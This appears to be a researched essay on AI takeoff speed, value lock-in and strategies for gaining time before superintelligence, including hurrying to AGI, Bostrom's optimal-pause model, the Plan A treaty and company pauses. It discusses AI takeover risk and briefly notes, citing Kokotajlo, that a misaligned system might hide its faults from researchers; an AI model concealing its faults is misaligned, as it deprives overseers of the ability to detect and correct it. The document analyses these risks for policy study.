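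MacAskill estimates that events this century will, on average, remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be. He expects most of that reduction to come from events other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. The figure is a personal judgement, but it illustrates how much someone can expect this century's events to influence the long term without believing that any regime will be perfectly stable.

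Damage can outlast the people who caused it. One of MacAskill's examples is the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. About 200,000 Cathars died, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. The political order that destroyed it is long gone, but the sect has not returned. Similarly, a regime that destroyed a language, a culture or a species could fall within a decade, and the loss would still be permanent.

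### A fast takeover that fails and a slow process that lasts

Takeoff speed doesn't determine how long the result lasts, as two invented futures show.

In the first scenario, takeoff lasts three months. A general and a dozen engineers use the resulting superintelligence to take control of every major government in nine days. They are afraid of it, so they forbid it to change itself, extend their lives or plan for the succession. Eleven years later the general dies. Two deputies each command half the robot army, and while they fight each other, one country after another regains its independence.

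In the second scenario, takeoff lasts fifteen years and nobody seizes anything. Sixty governments spend a decade negotiating a treaty that divides the resources of other star systems and assigns AGI systems to enforce it. Voters in nearly every country approve. The treaty treats digital minds as property, because most people in the 2040s doubt that they can feel anything. Any amendment needs the consent of all sixty governments. A century later, the evidence that digital minds suffer is overwhelming, but several governments depend on their labour and refuse to change the rule.

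Slow, peaceful lock-in may already be happening on a smaller scale. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn from text that those repetitions have influenced. It predicts that the loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs. The evidence is that the diversity of ideas dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT models and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but changes in who used the models or what they used them for might also explain it. A drop that lasts for months or years is also not yet lock-in.

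*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model of a population that often uses AI. Values become locked in most readily when developers align AI to a fixed set of norms and never update it. The harm then comes from alignment that succeeds in preserving what people once believed.

Takeoff speed may still affect the odds that a regime becomes permanent. A new regime is vulnerable until it has the technology to make itself stable, and in a fast takeoff that technology might arrive soon after the takeover. If a regime has a 5% chance of falling each year until then, its chance of surviving the wait is about 90% if the technology takes two years to arrive and 13% if it takes forty. A fast takeoff is therefore especially dangerous when someone has already taken power, because it gives others less time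 to remove them.

A fast takeoff could also make people more willing to accept controls. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to bring new weapons and persuasive new ideologies in quick succession, giving governments good reasons to introduce measures such as mass surveillance. Governments might intend these measures to be temporary, but longer lifespans would give rulers a selfish reason to keep them.

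A slow takeoff carries its own risk because it leaves more time for a society to choose lock-in. Karnofsky observes that a society that rejects lock-in can change its mind later, while one that chooses it may never be able to. If lock-in is possible and there is a 2% chance each year that some dominant society chooses it, the chance that one has done so after fifty years is 64%. Extra time helps if people use it to make that choice less likely, but if they merely wait, the chance that lock-in has occurred rises every year.

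### Choices that close early

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that not all preparation can be left to a superintelligence, because the chance to make several important choices will pass before a trustworthy one is available to help. The argument for waiting is that if superintelligence turns out to be misaligned, no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, it can advise people on everything else. The paper agrees that some work can wait, such as searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find faster.

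Some problems arise before superintelligence exists. People could use moderately capable AI to seize a government or a company, and then decide what superintelligence is used for. If they controlled it, asking it to restore the balance of power would be no use.

Early rules can also become the default. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted for nearly 60 years with little change. If industry then expanded a thousand-fold into space within a decade, rules written for a few satellites and moon landings might determine who owned most of the solar system.

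Elections and appointments follow schedules that don't depend on the pace of AI progress. An eight-month takeoff has only about a one in six chance of including a scheduled election for an office with a four-year term, whereas a fifteen-year takeoff would include at least three. In a fast takeoff, the people in charge when AGI arrives will usually still be in charge when superintelligence arrives, so voters who want a say in who those people are would have to act before takeoff starts.

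Agreements to share power depend on nobody knowing who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise now to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence, whoever develops it. Most governments value a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources much more than a 20% chance of controlling all of them, but this gives them a reason to share only until one side has won.

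The opportunity for a deal could disappear well before the race ends. Suppose each government values a share of the world's resources by its square root, so that the first tenth matters far more than the last, and a proposed deal gives the leader 80% and its rival 20%. The leader values 80% at about 0.89, compared with 1 for winning everything, so it will accept only while its chance of winning is below about 89%. The rival will accept only while its own chance is below about 45%. They can therefore agree while the leader's chance is between about 55% and 89%. In a slow takeoff, the leader might stay in that range for years. In a fast one, it could pass through in weeks, before diplomats had agreed on how to verify the deal.

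### When prevention fixes something else

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill accepts that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. He calls this the lock-in paradox. He wants humanity to reach a safe, stable condition and then debate what a good society would be for a long time, perhaps centuries, before it does anything irreversible. In the meantime, someone would have to stop countries from settling the stars or conquering one another.

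Hanson objects that any central power strong enough to hold back competition could also impose its own values permanently. He thinks values would converge much faster under such a power than through competition alone, and that MacAskill overlooks this danger. The criticism is serious because a world authority that prevented every rival from building superintelligence would also remove the threat of foreign attack, which in the table above was the last limit on how long a regime could survive.

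MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) warns that plans for one leading country or one joint AGI project carry a strong risk of creating a single, extremely powerful entity. He prefers versions in which several companies, branches of government or democratic countries share power within the project. Other protective measures involve similar trade-offs. Surveillance that catches someone making a biological weapon can also find dissidents, and a treaty that AGI systems enforce can prevent a war but might bind both sides long after they regret it.

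One remedy is to give every major new law or institution an expiry date, after which people must reapprove it. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Governments set up Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. MacAskill notes that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

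A law that expires after 20 years could last far too long during a fast takeoff. If technology advanced ten times faster than it does now, the law would remain in force through two centuries' worth of change at today's pace. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems had done a certain amount of computation.

An expiry date also works only if people are still free to refuse renewal. An authority that controlled the army could ignore the vote. One that had shaped its citizens' values, or supplied the AI advisers they relied on, could hold an honest vote every 19 years and win every time.

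## Whether the interval can be lengthened, and at what cost

Treaties, laws and safety research all take time, and a takeoff of a few months leaves very little. People have proposed gaining time either by reaching AGI sooner, in the hope that progress will be slower afterwards, or by slowing or stopping development once AI becomes dangerous.

### The case for reaching AGI sooner

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), chief executive Sam Altman argued for an early AGI. He compared the four combinations of short or long timelines with slow or fast takeoff, and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff would be the safest.

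Altman gave his reasons in one sentence, and later that year two writers on the forum LessWrong reconstructed the full argument in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. Neither worked at OpenAI, and they did not fully accept the argument. They agree that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be better still, because people would have more time before takeoff and just as much during it. The case for hurrying is that a slow takeoff becomes less likely the longer AGI takes to arrive.

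One reason is compute overhang, which is existing computing power that isn't yet used for AI. Suppose researchers could discover how to build AGI in either 2028 or 2040, and the world has 1,000 times as much computing power in 2040. In 2028, AI developers already use most of the best chips, so further progress has to wait for factories to make more. In 2040, developers could rent chips that had been doing other work and multiply their computing power within weeks. A ban on large training runs could have the same effect, because chips would pile up while it lasted.

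The other reason is coordination. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier. All of them were Western, most acknowledged that AI could be dangerous, and their need for computing power made them easy to identify. They might find it easier to agree to slow down at a dangerous moment than the larger and more varied group that could exist a decade later.

The argument also requires that time during takeoff be more valuable than time before it, partly because researchers would then have very powerful systems to study. If all this is right, a leading developer should use up any overhang, even if that brings AGI closer. Releasing a new model might also be safer than holding it back, because long gaps between releases would make each change more abrupt.

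### When hurrying pays

If hurrying gives up x months before takeoff to gain y months during it, hurrying is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth more than x/y months before it. For example, giving up twelve months to gain four is worthwhile only if each month gained is worth more than three of the months lost.

A commenter on the reconstruction used a six-month pause to estimate how time now trades against time during takeoff. Chips keep improving during the pause, so if hardware provides about half of all progress, developers gain three months' worth of progress as soon as they resume. The pause therefore adds six months now and removes three later, and hurrying does the reverse. The gain and loss balance if a month during takeoff is worth two months now. Another commenter guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make hurrying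 well worth it.

Hurrying toward takeoff means a certain loss of months beforehand in exchange for only a chance of more months during it. If hurrying gives up six months for a one in ten chance of adding three, the expected gain is 0.3 months. That is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth more than twenty times as much as a month before it.

The most basic objection is that developers can't choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. The commenter who raised it still favoured hurrying. They imagined two equally likely worlds. In the first, alignment is hard and takeoff is fast whatever companies do, and hurrying lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. Averaged across both worlds, the chance of survival is 25% with hurrying,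 compared with 3% without it.

Nearly all of that advantage comes from the guess that hurrying makes survival ten times more likely in the second world. If hurrying raised the chance there only from 45% to 50%, and patience gave a 10% chance in the first world, patience would give the higher overall chance of survival, 27.5% compared with 25%.

The premise about the value of late time has held up best since 2023, because investigators of the Hugging Face incident learned things they could not have learned from any experiment on 2023 models. Coordination looks harder. One early respondent to Altman's post complained that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race, and wondered whether the argument merely justified what Altman already wanted to do. American companies signed a joint safety accord in September 2026, but Chinese developers are now part of the race too.

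The overhang remains. By February 2024, critics were arguing that Altman's ambition to expand chip production undercut his strategy. If OpenAI can run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, as the earlier estimate suggests, it could switch computers from serving customers to research almost as soon as AI could do the work.

AI has advanced quickly, as the strategy required, but takeoff doesn't look slow. Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* quotes Altman as writing in a later essay that "the takeoff has started", and vibecodehq's *Sam Altman* reports him saying that it is faster than he originally expected. The argument could still be right, because a later AGI might have led to an even faster takeoff. But OpenAI predicted in 2023 that the final stages would probably go quickly even if the transition began slowly, and those are the stages where extra time would be most useful.

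### How long should people wait?

If time near the end is so valuable, people could also get more of it by pausing development at that point. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long a pause should last if the only aim is to give people alive today the longest and best lives. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that an aligned superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by cutting death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds. On these assumptions, launching it immediately is better than never launching it if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

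Waiting is often better than either option, because safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's simplest model, the risk at launch starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best waiting time is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, people should launch at once. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

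| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety research makes steady but slow progress. Researchers soon complete the work if progress is fast, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait for little benefit.

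A more detailed version assumes that researchers learn fastest just after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 10% a year for the five years after that. A month in the initial four-month period therefore reduces risk as much as eleven months before AGI, and a month in the following year as much as about three. After that, a month reduces risk no more than a month before AGI does. On these assumptions, the best pause is about four months if the initial risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

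If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan in the model would often be to hurry towards it and then pause, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With an initial risk of 20%, the best plan is to skip all five years before AGI and then pause for 1.3 years, which would lower the risk to about 10%. But if people hurried and then failed to pause, the risk would stay at 20%, whereas taking the five years without pausing afterwards would have lowered it to 12%. Like Altman's strategy, this one depends on someone being able to stop later.

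Bostrom also finds that people should not fix the length of a pause in advance if they can test the system. In some scenarios, tests lengthen the average wait and lower the risk at launch. In others, they shorten the wait, because repeated passing test results show that waiting longer is unnecessary.

Bostrom's conclusions depend heavily on counting only people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and on this view those deaths count heavily against delay. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, the only reason not to wait is the risk that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If that risk is 0.1% a year, and the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait that gives humanity the best chance of survival is about 29 years, compared with an optimal wait of eight months in Bostrom's model.

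Even people who care only about their own lives would disagree about timing. With an initial risk of 50% and the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of four months for someone who expects to live another ten years, and almost thirteen years for someone who expects to live another sixty.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not consider future generations. One commenter objects that few readers will notice how much depends on this assumption, though another points out that the paper's subtitle mentions it. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI development, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances, but Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

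### A slowdown by treaty

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for a much longer slowdown. In its scenario, the United States and China follow a course called Plan A and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

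Kokotajlo explains the plan in an interview summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It has four principles:

- Governments forbid rapid intelligence explosions, so that AI research continues at a more ordinary pace.
- Companies publish how they train their models, which helps safety researchers and makes violations easier to detect.
- Several companies in several countries catch up with the leader, so that none gains overwhelming power.
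- If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has built since it began.

In the story, AI becomes as good as top human experts in the mid-2030s, and governments hold it there while enormous numbers of AI researchers work on alignment. The interval between AGI and superintelligence therefore lasts about five years, and can last longer if alignment remains unsolved. Life still changes very quickly, with world output roughly doubling every year and only 8% of Americans in paid jobs by 2036 or 2037.

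Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough, even with expert AI help, because a misaligned system might hide its faults. Developers might also have to start over several times with a different design. He thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade.

Plan A argues that governments could check compliance, since about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres. Monitoring equipment might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. But it gives something like this plan only a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it did.

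*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the amount of effort put into safety, and the size of the "safety tax" developers can bear, matter more than the number of years gained. The safety tax is the extra money or time a safer system requires, or the performance it loses. By this measure, two years in which companies devote half their computing power to safety could be better than ten in which they devote almost none.

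### How a pause could make takeoff faster

Plan A restricts improvements in software but lets countries keep building data centres, which recreates the problem of compute overhang. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates how much faster an intelligence explosion could be if the deal broke down. Total computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

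A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replies that some steps take time however many computers are available. Suppose 10% of the work in a year-long explosion is experiments that nobody can speed up. Even if everything else went 600 times faster, the explosion would take about 37 days. That is much longer than a day, but far too short for a government to pass a law.

The plan would make the extra computing power easy to destroy. The United States would put its data centres in a country such as Mongolia, where China could reach them, and China would put its own in a country such as Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival government.

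Forethought doubts that the threat would be believable. A country that broke the deal might finish before anyone noticed, or copy its models elsewhere before its data centres were destroyed. The other government might also decide not to act. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works if both sides hold back, this arrangement requires one side to be willing to attack and to lose its own data centres in return. The attacker might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

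Forethought tentatively prefers the reverse order, starting with a freeze on the supply of computing power while software improves slowly. This avoids the overhang. It also lets governments allow more chips later, whereas owners would fiercely resist destroying chips they already had. But software is easier to steal or develop in secret than a data centre, and smaller, more efficient models may reason in ways that people cannot read.

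Some evidence suggests that limits on computing power would slow AI down. In a model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete. If the time horizon now doubles every four months, six doublings would then take four years instead of two. One commenter in a discussion of *AI 2040* thinks heavy restrictions could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

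Another commenter there fears that researchers will discover a method so efficient that superintelligence can run on modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict the sharing of AI research. Kokotajlo replies that restrictions would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. If small groups could make such a discovery, neither treaty would be enough to prevent a fast takeoff.

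### Christiano's case for pausing now

Christiano made a more urgent proposal in November 2026. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Patel reports that he wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes a broader condition, that both security and alignment be ready.

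A company that notices its AI becoming dangerous can stop safely only if nobody else can carry on with the same AI. If China stole the model during an intelligence explosion, the company could no longer slow down safely. Suppose a company has a six-month lead and wants to spend all of it on safety. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone steals its model, the company has a 53% chance of getting through the pause without a theft. Better security that cut the monthly risk to 1% would raise that chance to 94%. By giving the company time to improve security, Christiano's pause would make a later and more valuable pause possible.

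His probabilities have different conditions attached, so they are easy to misquote.

| Estimate | Condition | Period |
|---|---|---|
| About a one in three chance of superintelligence | Developers do not slow down | One year |
| A takeover risk nearer 10% than 1% | Christiano's overall view | One year |
| A takeover risk significantly above 10% | Developers go at full speed without precautions that slow them much | One year |
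| A 50% chance of disaster, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase | Developers press ahead as fast as they can | None given |

The overhang problem applies here too. Suppose laboratories paused algorithmic research for a year while computing power grew fivefold, roughly the yearly growth that Plan A assumes for the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion would then be about three times as fast, so one that would have taken twelve months would take four. The pause would add twelve months before takeoff but shorten takeoff by eight. Considering only time, this would be a net loss if a month during takeoff were worth more than a month and a half before it.

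But better security might let laboratories pause again later, and a second pause of eight months would recover everything they lost. The proposal is therefore much stronger if laboratories use the first pause to secure their models and are willing to pause again. They could also limit the loss by building fewer data centres in the meantime.

### Rivals who keep going

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His second essay on the subject, published on November 30, includes a proposal for a legal speed limit on AI's self-improvement, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

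Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, which would gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

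Lifland's main argument is that the United States' lead over China is far shorter than the many years he thinks it will take to make the risk very small. If the lead were eight months, American companies acting alone could pause for eight months before China caught up. The pause could last somewhat longer if China depends on American discoveries, as Kokotajlo believes. If China progressed at half the speed during the pause, catching up would take sixteen months, which is still much too short if alignment needs five years.

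A treaty could allow a longer slowdown, but it might strengthen China. Forethought expects Plan A to bring China almost level with the United States in computing power and algorithms. If the deal then collapsed, China would be more likely to win the race, and Forethought thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a global dictatorship. It still judges that Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover more than it would increase this danger.

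A single company could also pause without committing itself to falling behind. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company halt its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. In a three-month trial, the company would lose at most three months of its lead and would learn whether rivals were willing to stop. Irving admits that such a pause is harder to promise than it sounds. The company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

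### Controls that outlast the danger

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could push AI research into the armed forces, where there is less public oversight. Enforcing a pause might also require a powerful system of control, which a government might later use for other purposes.

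The risk of a pause becoming permanent depends on who imposes it. A company that uses its lead to work on safety has to resume development when a rival catches up, so its pause is unlikely to be permanent. A government ban can last longer, and an international ban with strict enforcement could last indefinitely, because AI development could not continue anywhere else. Bostrom worries that people might then never receive the benefits of superintelligence.

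Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of stopping AI development for too long. She argues that if superintelligence would be so beneficial, people are unlikely to forget about it forever. She compares people who worry about this risk to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.

Grace's argument is convincing for a society whose people can still change their minds. It is weaker if the officials who enforce the ban also gain the power to stop anyone from lifting it. Plan A tries to reduce that danger by having each country regulate its own companies while the others check that it does, instead of creating a single global regulator.
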